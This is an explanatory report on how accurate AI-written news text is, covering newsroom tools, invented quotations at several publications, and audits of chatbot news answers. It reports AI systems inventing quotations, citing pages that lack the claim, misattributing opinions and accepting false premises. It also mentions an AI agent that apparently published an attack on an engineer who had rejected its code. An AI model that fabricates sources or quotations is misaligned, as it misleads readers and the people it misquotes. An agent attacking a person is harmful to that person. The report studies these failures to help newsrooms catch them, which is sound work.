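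A few days later, Tani (2025) revealed in *'Iterate through'* that testers had failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts in three rounds of the company's own tests before the release. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the model's instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes". The product team recommended a release anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

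These are the highest failure rates that any publisher's tests recorded in these cases, but most of the claims listeners heard may still have been sound. The newsroom's testers judged each script as a whole, as publishable or not, and were told to fail it when in doubt. Suppose a script makes 20 claims, each with the same independent chance p of being bad, and one bad claim is enough to fail it. The script then passes with probability (1 − p)^20. A failure rate of 68% implies that p is about 5.5%, and a rate of 84% implies about 8.8%. On these assumptions, more than nine claims in ten were sound. Testers may also have failed some scripts for their tone or pronunciation, in which case the share of unsupported claims was lower still.

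The Post defended the launch to TheWrap as normal product development: "This is how products get built and developed in the digital age." Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, offered a contrasting view in the same article, *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. He said that being right nine times out of ten may satisfy a technology company but not a newspaper, which depends on its integrity.

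Personalisation also makes errors hard to correct. A newspaper normally attaches a correction to the original article, where later readers will see it. Listeners who choose different topics and lengths hear different scripts, so an error in one may never occur in another. The Post's app instead advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized* (2025), but few people will do that while driving or washing up.

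### When a journalist checks first

Other publishers require a journalist to read the text before it goes out. Gannett adopted this rule for the "key points" it began adding to some USA Today stories in 2024, after the trouble with its automated sports reports. A notice under the bullet points states that a journalist has reviewed them, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Tries AI In Bullet-Point Article Summaries*, but it doesn't give the results of these reviews.

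Bergens Tidende estimates that about one in ten of its draft summaries needs a fix before publication. If reviewers there caught four faults in five, about 2% of the published summaries would still contain one. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has published the share of faults that reviewers catch, but it shows why a low number of corrections may reflect good reviewing more than a good model.

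In late 2025, Business Insider began publishing short AI-written news stories under the supervision of editors. Tani's first report on the Post's podcasts mentions that Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen of these by then and had made a minor correction to one. That is a correction rate of at least 9%, but the sample is very small. With one correction in 11 stories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

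The Daily Beast used AI for its "cheats", summaries of about 150 words. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment in which an error got through despite guardrails.

Even reviewers who know a story well can miss errors in an AI-written version of it. McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent that rewrites finished stories for different audiences. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

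These reporters knew the material as well as anyone could. That may have made the error harder to spot, because each detail in the sentence was familiar and true of one of the women. To find the error, they had to check which woman each detail belonged to, and a quick read for unfamiliar facts would have missed it. CJR adds that the tool had given reporters a new layer of checking.

The Bee removed the line and published no correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said the reporters had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. He described the change as a clarification, while CJR described it as the removal of an error.

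### The errors by type

All five types of unsupported claim now have examples from working newsrooms:

| Type | What the publisher's software produced | What was true | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | The Basket Weavers Guild is lobbying Congress. (Politico) | There is no such guild. | Called the tool a work in progress, and later closed it |
| Distorted | A deposit of $10,000 at 3% earns $10,300 in a year. (CNET) | It earns $300. | Published a long correction and audited the other stories |
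| Distorted | The steelworkers' union opposes the mill owner's plans. (Bloomberg) | The union did not oppose them. | Removed the summary |
| Given to the wrong person | The district attorney faces murder charges. (Hoodline) | His office had charged someone else. | Blamed a typo |
| Given to the wrong person | Biden's oil policies, with a list of Trump's (Politico) | The policies were Trump's. | Closed the tool in 2026 |
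| Out of date | The Supreme Court may overturn Roe v. Wade. (Politico) | It had done so in 2022. | Fixed the error |
| Joined from sources that do not belong together | One account combining several women's experiences (Sacramento Bee) | The experiences were separate. | Removed the line without a correction |

Some of these could go in another row. The Bee's sentence also attributed one woman's experience to another, and the report on the basket weavers linked an invented lobbyist to a real proposal. Bloomberg omitted the attribution for the tariff date, which changed the meaning of the claim.

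Mistakes about who did or said something are common. Besides the two in the table, the Post's podcasts attributed quotations to the wrong people and presented sources' opinions as the newspaper's. This is probably because shortening a text preserves names and statements more reliably than the phrases that connect them. In Hoodline's article, a lost line break was enough to cause the mistake. A claim can be wrong even when its names and numbers all appear in the source, so a checker has to verify the whole claim, including who did what and when.

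These examples don't show how often each type of error occurs, because reporters wrote about the ones that were embarrassing or easy to explain. A false murder charge is more newsworthy than an incomplete company name, but incomplete names were among the routine faults CNET found when it reread everything.

### Why a count of corrections is too low

An error enters the public record only if someone notices it and the publisher then admits it, so published corrections undercount errors. Suppose a newsroom publishes 1,000 summaries and 50 contain an unsupported claim. If readers and staff notice one in five of these, the newsroom learns of ten. If it issues corrections for half of those and silently edits the rest, the public sees five. The error rate calculated from corrections would be 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

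CNET is an example of the first loss. When Futurism examined the explainer on compound interest, outsiders could point to only one faulty story. A few days later, the audit of all 77 stories found that 41 needed correction. The count rose because someone had read the same articles more carefully. The Sacramento Bee and Politico's Live Summaries are examples of the second loss, since both publishers removed text without publishing a correction. The public knows about those errors only because journalists elsewhere wrote about them.

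Whether anyone notices an error also depends on its subject. The people who caught these mistakes mostly knew the facts already. Techdirt's writer lived in the county whose prosecutor Hoodline had accused, and Wittenberg covers the subjects she used to test Report Builder and could tell one president's policies from another's. A wrong date in a summary of a Danish pension reform would be much more likely to go unnoticed if most of the readers were American.

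Even the corrections that publishers issue are hard to count. In the last week of March 2025, a Google search by The Washington Times found at least 20 Bloomberg stories with a withdrawn summary, while The New York Times counted at least three dozen corrected summaries. The two newspapers may have defined their terms differently, but the casual search turned up little more than half of the larger count even though Bloomberg had labelled its corrections.

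Some corrections, however, have nothing to do with unsupported claims. CNET's 41 include stories in which editors found only vague wording, and a newsroom might withdraw a summary for breaking its style rules. One correction can also cover several errors, as with the five in the article on compound interest. A count of corrections is therefore a lower bound on the number of stories that needed repair, but only a rough guide to the number of unsupported claims, although it is far more likely to be too low than too high.

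Corrections are therefore a poor basis for comparing publishers. A newsroom that audits its AI text and corrects every error will publish more corrections than one that never checks. CNET's 53% correction rate, for example, is notorious largely because CNET audited its AI-written articles.

### Are the errors few relative to output?

Publishers usually answer that errors are rare given how much they publish. Bloomberg told The New York Times that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent" of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. Siegler, who quotes the statement, replied that even a 1% failure rate was too high for text placed so prominently above reporters' work. Checking whether Bloomberg's figures are consistent with each other is a simpler test.

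Darcy found the feature on most Bloomberg stories, so 1,000 summaries a day is a cautious guess. At that rate, Bloomberg would have published 56,000 summaries in the eight weeks to late March. If 1% of them failed, there were 560 failures, but The New York Times had found only about 36 corrections, which would be 6% of the failures and 0.06% of all the summaries.

The gap has several possible explanations. Journalists may have removed many failing summaries before readers saw them. Others may have failed only on style and not needed a correction. The word "currently" may mean that the 99% describes only the latest version of the system, though an earlier version would presumably have been worse. Or most of the errors may have stayed online without anyone noticing. Only this last explanation would be a serious criticism of Bloomberg, and readers cannot rule it out from its statement. The 99%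 has the same weakness as AP's figure of 1% for its earnings stories, because neither publisher explained how it counted.

The correction rate depends heavily on the denominator. Guglielmo noted that the 77 AI-assisted stories were about 1% of what CNET published in the same period, which implies a total of roughly 7,700 items. The 41 corrected stories are 53% of the AI-assisted ones but only about 0.5% of all items published. Both percentages are correct, but the second does not measure the tool's accuracy, because about 99% of the items in its denominator were not part of the test.

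| Publisher | What failed | Share | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Stories that needed any correction | 53% of 77 | Its editors, rereading every story |
| Washington Post | Scripts that testers would not approve | 68–84%, over three rounds | Its testers, told to fail doubtful scripts |
| Bergens Tidende | Drafts that needed a fix | About 10% | An editor's estimate |
| Bloomberg | Summaries below editorial standards | 1% | The company, by an unstated method |

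These shares can't be used to rank the four systems, because the tasks and the judges' standards differed. CNET's tool wrote from an outline in 2022, Bloomberg's condensed a finished article in 2025, and a long podcast script has more chances to fail than a few bullet points. Still, the two high figures come from people who systematically read the output looking for faults, while the two low ones come from statements by managers or spokespeople. No published audit has yet supported the claim that errors are few.

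One Bloomberg editor could do such an audit in only a little over two working weeks, comparing 500 randomly chosen summaries with their articles at ten minutes each. If five of the summaries contained an unsupported claim, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, with a margin of error from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

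## How did invented quotations get past editors?

Software wrote the faulty texts at Bloomberg and Politico. In 2026 publishers also had to correct invented quotations in work published under the names of writers who had used language models. This happened at the American technology site Ars Technica, The New York Times and the Danish newspaper Berlingske. It also happened in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, and in a book about AI and truth by the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum.

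### Where the original words were lost

On 13 February Ars Technica ran an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent and then blogged about the attack on him that the agent had apparently published in response. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, wanted exact passages from his sources for an outline. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards first tried an experimental extraction tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why. Edwards said that during that exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. He was working from bed with a fever and did not compare the quotations with the blog post.

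Shambaugh wrote that the quotations looked as though they came from his post but "never existed", according to Techdirt, and that Ars Technica had not contacted him. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down after two days.

On 14 April, The New York Times's Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation ran on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May. The newspaper then replaced it with words from a speech he had given in April, and explained that an AI tool had summarised his views and "rendered" the summary as a quotation. In a note that Willison reproduced in *Quoting New York Times Editors’ Note*,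 the editors added that Poilievre had not used "turncoats" in the April speech.

Vandermeersch, who was writing about journalism as a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise reports. He then wrote from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate", as he put it in *I am admitting my mistake*. NRC found fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces (28%) he had written since October 2025, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reports dozens of fake quotations in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*. Vandermeersch admitted that he had known some of the quotations were wrong and had not corrected them.

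Berlingske's article, from May, covered a report by Denmark's official economic advisers on whether to protect drinking water by treating it or by banning pesticides. It quoted three professors. Another newspaper, Information, could not trace two of them, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026). The third, Hans Estrup Andersen, shared his name with a real researcher who worked at a different university and had never spoken to Berlingske. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that the journalist had used an internal AI tool in breach of the newspaper's guidelines (Aarli-Grøndalen, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, 2026). It is unclear what the journalist asked the tool to do, or whether any of the professors' remarks came from a real interview.

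Five days after Rosenbaum's book, *The Future of Truth*, came out, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Checks eventually found problems with 26 quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. If he is right, a quotation could have been accurate in an early draft and wrong in the printed book. Checking quotations only when they first enter a manuscript would miss this change, so someone has to check the final text.

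| Work | Original material | What took its place | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | A blog post | A paraphrase from a ChatGPT session | The man it misquoted |
| The New York Times | A politician's public statements | An AI summary of his views | Apparently a reader |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter | Reports | AI summaries of the reports | A journalist writing for NRC |
| Berlingske | An economic report; for the professors, no known source | Text from an internal AI tool | A journalist at Information |
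| *The Future of Truth* | Books, papers and interviews | Quotations that AI had supplied or changed | A New York Times reporter |

The reader who spotted the Poilievre quotation questioned it on Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The correction came 16 days later.

Edwards and Vandermeersch both described their errors as paraphrases. This is plausible for Edwards's errors at Ars, where he had a blog post to paraphrase, although the site's editor-in-chief called the quotations fabricated. It is a poor explanation for some of Vandermeersch's errors. He had quoted eight people in a piece about Journalism 2050, an issue of the magazine CJR, and the journalist who investigated him could not find their words there or anywhere else. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the eight, objects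 that nobody can paraphrase words that did not exist. An editor can correct a paraphrase by replacing it with the sentence it came from, but has to remove an invented remark, along with any argument that depends on it.

### How a note becomes the source

In all five cases the writer, at some point, relied on a model's text in place of the original. An invented example shows how little has to go wrong:

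| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| What the headteacher told parents | "I can't promise the school will stay open, but nobody has asked me to close it." |
| The model's note | Headteacher: "The school may close." |
| The article | "The school may close," the headteacher told parents. |

The quotation in the article matches the note exactly. The error was made earlier, when the model shortened the remark but kept the quotation marks. In a reporter's own notebook, quotation marks mean that the reporter took down the exact words. A language model generates quotations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so its quotation marks do not guarantee that the words were copied. Once the notes are filed together, the two kinds of quotation look identical. A research agent that writes from another agent's notes without reopening the source page also risks repeating an invented quotation.

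Almost everything around an invented quotation can be true. Shambaugh was a real engineer, the dispute had happened, and his blog post was online and only days old. A citation to the post would have passed every surface metric and a relevance check.

Even a check of whether the source supports the claim can fail here, because a quotation implies both that the speaker expressed a certain view and that the speaker used these words. An entailment check that looked only at meaning would approve a good summary of Poilievre's opinions presented as a quotation, even if he never used those words.

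In one respect, a better model makes invented quotations harder for editors to catch, because the more accurately it summarises someone's views, the more its false quotations sound like that person. The New York Times found that a quotation from the author Lee McIntyre in Rosenbaum's book contained several added words. McIntyre said that the result did not misrepresent him, so readers could hardly have noticed the error by asking whether he would say it.

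Rosenbaum's book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged its citations. Rosenbaum says that he and they caught the obvious errors, such as dead links, false document numbers and quotations with no source, but missed some that "read cleanly". Fact-checkers have traditionally assumed that a writer copied a direct quotation from somewhere, so they worry more about a missing source than about the wording.

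### Matching the words

The remedy is to look for the quotation in the original:

1. Open the original document, recording or transcript. A summary, a set of notes or another outlet's article will not do.
2. Search for everything between the quotation marks, ignoring differences in line breaks and in the shape of apostrophes.
3. Confirm who said it, when and on what occasion.
4. Read the sentences before and after it.

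An editor could have checked the quotations in the Ars article in perhaps a minute by searching one blog post for a few sentences. The search is also easy to automate, because software can extract the text between quotation marks and look for it in the cited page. Unlike a judge model, the software doesn't have to interpret anything, so it gives the same result every time.

Editors have to check quotations against the original source because false quotations spread. For more than two weeks, anyone who looked up Poilievre's supposed remark could have found it in The New York Times.

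Searching for only part of a quotation can miss an error, as Berlingske's article shows. Besides the professors' remarks, the article contained a faulty quotation from the economists' report. Berlingske quoted the economists as writing, in translation, that treatment "has to become very cheap" before it would be preferable to a ban. The report has the same words, but with "despite uncertainty about both estimates" after "treatment". In the Danish text, everything after the first word of Berlingske's version matches the report exactly. An editor who searched for the second half of the sentence would have found a match and accepted the quotation. A search for the whole quotation would have failed and exposed the missing caveat.

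The third step catches correctly worded quotations that are attributed to the wrong source. Rosenbaum's book credited a remark by the data journalist Meredith Broussard to one of her books, but she had made it in an interview with the programme Marketplace Tech. This step matters most for very short quotations. A word such as "turncoats" may appear in many political speeches, so finding it in one is weak evidence of who used it and about whom.

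When the original is an interview, the checker needs the recording or has to contact the speaker. Calling the real Hans Estrup Andersen would have revealed that Berlingske had never interviewed him. Speakers are less reliable on exact wording. The CJR writer spent many minutes searching for where she might have made the remark about "immersive knowledge" that Vandermeersch attributed to her. She doubted the quotation but could not rule it out from memory. Rosenbaum used both methods for the new edition, correcting a false quotation from the journalist Kara Swisher and texting her to confirm it.

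Editors should check every quotation. As with AP's earnings stories, random spot checks would let most of the errors through.

### What matching cannot settle

A genuine quotation can fail to match, most often because it has been translated. The Danish economists' phrase could become "has to become very cheap" or "will need to be very cheap", and a search for one version would not find the other. The checker has to compare the translation with the original sentence, which is easier if the writer has kept the two side by side.

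Spoken quotations are also hard to check. Without a transcript to search, someone has to listen to the recording. Software can produce a transcript, but it may get a name wrong or drop a "not", and a quotation that matched the faulty transcript would still be wrong. Reporters also leave out hesitations and repeated words, so an acceptable quotation may not match a precise transcript exactly.

Journalists also make legitimate changes to quotations, such as shortening them with an ellipsis, adding a name in square brackets or putting "she said" in the middle. The check can handle these by splitting the quotation at each mark and searching for the pieces in order. A person still has to decide whether the missing words mattered. An ellipsis in Berlingske's version of the economists' sentence would have shown readers that it had been shortened, but not that both estimates were uncertain.

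A quotation can mislead even when every piece of it is real. Maher reported that in 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CTV combined several clips of Poilievre in a way that misrepresented him, and that it later apologised. Each clip would have matched the recording. This kind of error is older than language models, and only the fourth step, reading or listening to the surrounding words, would reveal it.

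The errors of 2026 were mostly simpler, so matching quotations against the source text is a good first test, provided that someone checks the quotations that fail and reads the context of those that pass.

### Rules for attributed material

The publishers first dealt with the people responsible. Ars and Edwards parted ways, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. Berlingske suspended its journalist and had an outside consultant review the journalist's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found small errors in four articles, none connected with AI, and the journalist returned to work in June, according to B.T. The review was a useful precaution, since Vandermeersch's newsletter shows that one false quotation can be a sign of many.

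Both newsrooms already had rules against misusing AI. Ars required clear labels on AI-generated material, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, said the article had broken the site's written policy, according to 404 Media. Berlingske did not allow AI to write articles and required a journalist to rework anything its AI tools produced. Jensen said the journalist had plainly broken both rules.

However, a reporter can obey a ban on AI-written articles and still copy a false quotation from a chatbot. Edwards said that he and his colleague had written the text themselves, and that he had wanted the extraction tool only for a list of references.

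After the retraction, Ars promised readers a guide to how it does and does not use AI. CJR reported that The New York Times emailed its freelancers a reminder about material they must not submit. However, the newspaper's own bureau chief wrote the Poilievre article.

Banning the use of AI to extract or summarise anything a reporter will attribute to a person or document would address the cause more directly. It would have ruled out Edwards's extraction tool and the ChatGPT session, as well as Vandermeersch's summaries and the quotations he took from them. Some critics would go further. In the Danish opinion piece *Journalist om Berlingske-skandale* (Politiken, 2026), the journalist Kurt Strand urged the news industry to pull hard on the handbrake. Fintan O'Toole, in *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (The Irish Times, 2026), called an AI-generated article "fundamentally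 phoney" even when its contents are accurate, because the journalist doesn't really know whether they are true.

O'Toole's objection applies strongly to Vandermeersch, who published statements he had no grounds to believe. It applies less to a reporter who uses a model to find a passage and then reads it, because that reporter knows whether the quotation is accurate.

A complete ban would also rule out uses of AI that could help reporters find stories. One newsroom leader told CJR that too few reporters cover city council and school board meetings, and hoped that AI could transcribe and summarise the meetings so that reporters could spot potential stories. The leader's newsroom does not use generative AI to create text. Reporters would still make calls and investigate, so they would use the summary as a tip, not as a source.

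A narrower rule could keep this benefit by letting reporters use AI to locate material but requiring them to copy every quotation from the original themselves. Suppose a model goes through a three-hour council meeting and lists five moments worth hearing, each with its time in the recording. Listening to two minutes around each one takes ten minutes and gives the reporter the councillors' actual words. The reporter will also notice if the model described a moment wrongly, but will not hear the most important moment if the model left it off the list, which may happen.

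Either rule is hard to enforce by reading the finished article, because a quotation copied from a chatbot looks the same as one copied from a recording. Rosenbaum disclosed in his book that he had used AI, but readers still couldn't tell which quotations to doubt. An editor can enforce either rule by asking for the location of each quotation, such as a paragraph or a time in a recording, and checking it before publication.

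## How often do AI assistants misreport the news they cite?

Editors missed the invented quotations of 2026, but when someone asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini about the news, no editor sees the answer. Several audits have measured how often these answers go wrong, with headline figures ranging from about one in eight to almost one in two. Much of the difference comes from what each audit counted.

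### Audits from the second half of 2026

In the newest audit, in October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the American midterm elections, working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft replied with a general statement.

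Voting questions have official answers, so the 13.9% measures truth, not faithfulness to a source.

In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots handle propaganda. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, however, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published articles about them.

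These results concern whether an answer is true. The largest study of whether news answers match their cited sources dates from 2025.

### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They also rated 353 answers to local questions, but the headline figures exclude those answers.

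For each criterion, the journalists chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria had similar thresholds.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
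| Opinion or comment wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used or named its content |

The rows add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several problems. If minor issues count too, 81% of answers are flawed.

Some of the errors would be hard to spot even with the source open. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers appear in the source, but 219 was the number of events researchers had recorded. They had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, which is 86% rather than the 11% implied by ChatGPT's answer.

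In another case, Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a trial of a bird flu vaccine "is underway in Oxford". This claim would have passed an entailment check that ignored the date. A third kind of error was a real link to a page that lacked the claim. Perplexity cited a page from Tagesschau, a German news programme, for the claim that Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page contained no such description. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations".

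Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with the quotation's accuracy. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. It also gave two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

### Accurate answers with bad sourcing

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been 18% instead of 31%.

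Although Gemini had the worst sourcing, it made the fewest significant factual errors, leaving quotations aside. The EBU counted such errors in 94 of Gemini's 675 answers, or 14%, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three assistants. An audit would therefore have ranked Gemini last if it measured only sourcing and first if it measured only general accuracy.

When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini wrote that CBC News reports highlighted the role of climate change, but linked to a page from NPR. A reader could use that page to check the point about climate change, but not whether CBC had made it.

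The 31% figure is the study's closest measure of source faithfulness, but it also includes answers with no citation to check. The EBU counted every answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue. Gemini gave no such link in 42% of its answers, or about 280, which make up a third of all the sourcing failures. If these answers are not counted as failures, the figure falls to about 21% of all answers. A missing link lowers citation recall but does not change citation precision.

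The Tow Center had already found weak sourcing in March 2025, when it compared eight AI search engines. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* concluded that they were "all bad at citing news".

### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC ran a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024 and found a significant issue in 51% of answers. The only fair comparison is with the 37% found in the BBC's own part of the 2025 study, because the difference between 51% and the international figure of 45% also reflects differences between languages and judges.

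The BBC rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of that size, chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 14 percentage points. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and chance could easily explain that.

The test conditions also changed. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement. But the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance the second time, so fewer of the stories were still developing, which probably made the test easier. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

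In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis". No second international round appears to have followed by December 2026, so the 45% figure is for assistants that are now about a year and a half old.

### Objections to the broadcasters' study

One weakness is that each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. In 54% of Gemini's answers, journalists found phrases such as "according to Radio France" without a link that backed them up. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction, in which case its sourcing would look better in normal use.

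The test probably also helped the assistants by giving them access to pages they can't read in ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting answers.

The journalists may also have applied different standards. Although the questions were the same, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The assistants may work better in some languages than in others, but the EBU accepts that differences in how journalists used the scale probably contributed. Project teams rechecked every significant issue before submitting the data, but the published method does not report how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating.

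The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, and in the report they ask for more control over how AI companies use their work and for regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The EBU was still citing the 45% in July 2026, when it called for "enforceable accountability from AI companies" at an event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

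The broadcasters' interest is a better reason to question their choice of headline than to dismiss the ratings. Anyone can check the published examples against their sources without trusting the broadcasters. The headline figure, that 45% of answers had a significant issue, combines misquotations with missing links and missing background, and many readers will take it to mean that 45% of answers were false. The study's figure for significant inaccuracy is 20%.

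In a paper that the EBU quotes, OpenAI researchers argue that training and evaluation reward models for "guessing over acknowledging uncertainty", which could explain some of these errors. The broadcasters' results fit this account, since the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Questions about the same day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for single facts from the news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options. A typical question asked for the host city of a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search then answered every question, usually within a day of the article's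 publication.

The models chose the right option 88.1% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, compared with 95.0% for Grok 4, but this narrow lead means little because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

Multiple choice makes the task easier. The researchers had the chatbots answer one day's questions from April both with and without the options. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three judge models marked the answers. Readers who question a chatbot have no options to choose from, so the lower figures are closer to normal use.

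Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered 10–12%, the figure in English sources. In Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet.

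Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. BBC Hindi also published more local stories, and the chatbots did worse on those in every language.

### Faithful to the wrong page

Search problems caused most of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details, for a total of 71.5%. The classification is approximate, because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

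The answer about Indian sailors belongs to the second group. The chatbot reported its English source correctly, but the test marked the answer wrong because the question was about the BBC's figure. The answer would have passed an audit that compared each claim with its cited page.

Mistakes in handling a source that the chatbot had already found were much rarer. They fell into five categories: attributing a fact to the wrong person, misreading the text, confusing dates, dropping a qualifier such as "proposed", and overriding the evidence with the model's own beliefs. Together these made up 289 errors, or 2.3% of all 12,600 answers. This is a low estimate of unfaithfulness, because each answer had to state only one fact and the answer options made that fact harder to distort.

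The 2.3% also leaves out correct answers with bad citations, because an accuracy test does not cover citations. When the researchers switched off web search, the chatbots still correctly answered 51–61% of the questions from the American and Canadian service, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They must have relied on training, inference or luck. With search on, a chatbot could answer the same way and then cite a page that does not contain the fact.

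How often a chatbot cites pages doesn't help a reader judge its answers either. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth out of six for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of answers, and came third. The researchers recorded how often each chatbot cited something and which websites it used, but these records don't show whether the cited pages supported the answers.

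### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about real BBC stories and changed one detail in each. One question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The answer options included 53%, which counted as a mistake, and "Insufficient information to answer".

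Four chatbots answered 100 such questions each. On ordinary questions from the same service, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

With six options, guessing would give about 17%, so GPT-5 did little better than chance. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

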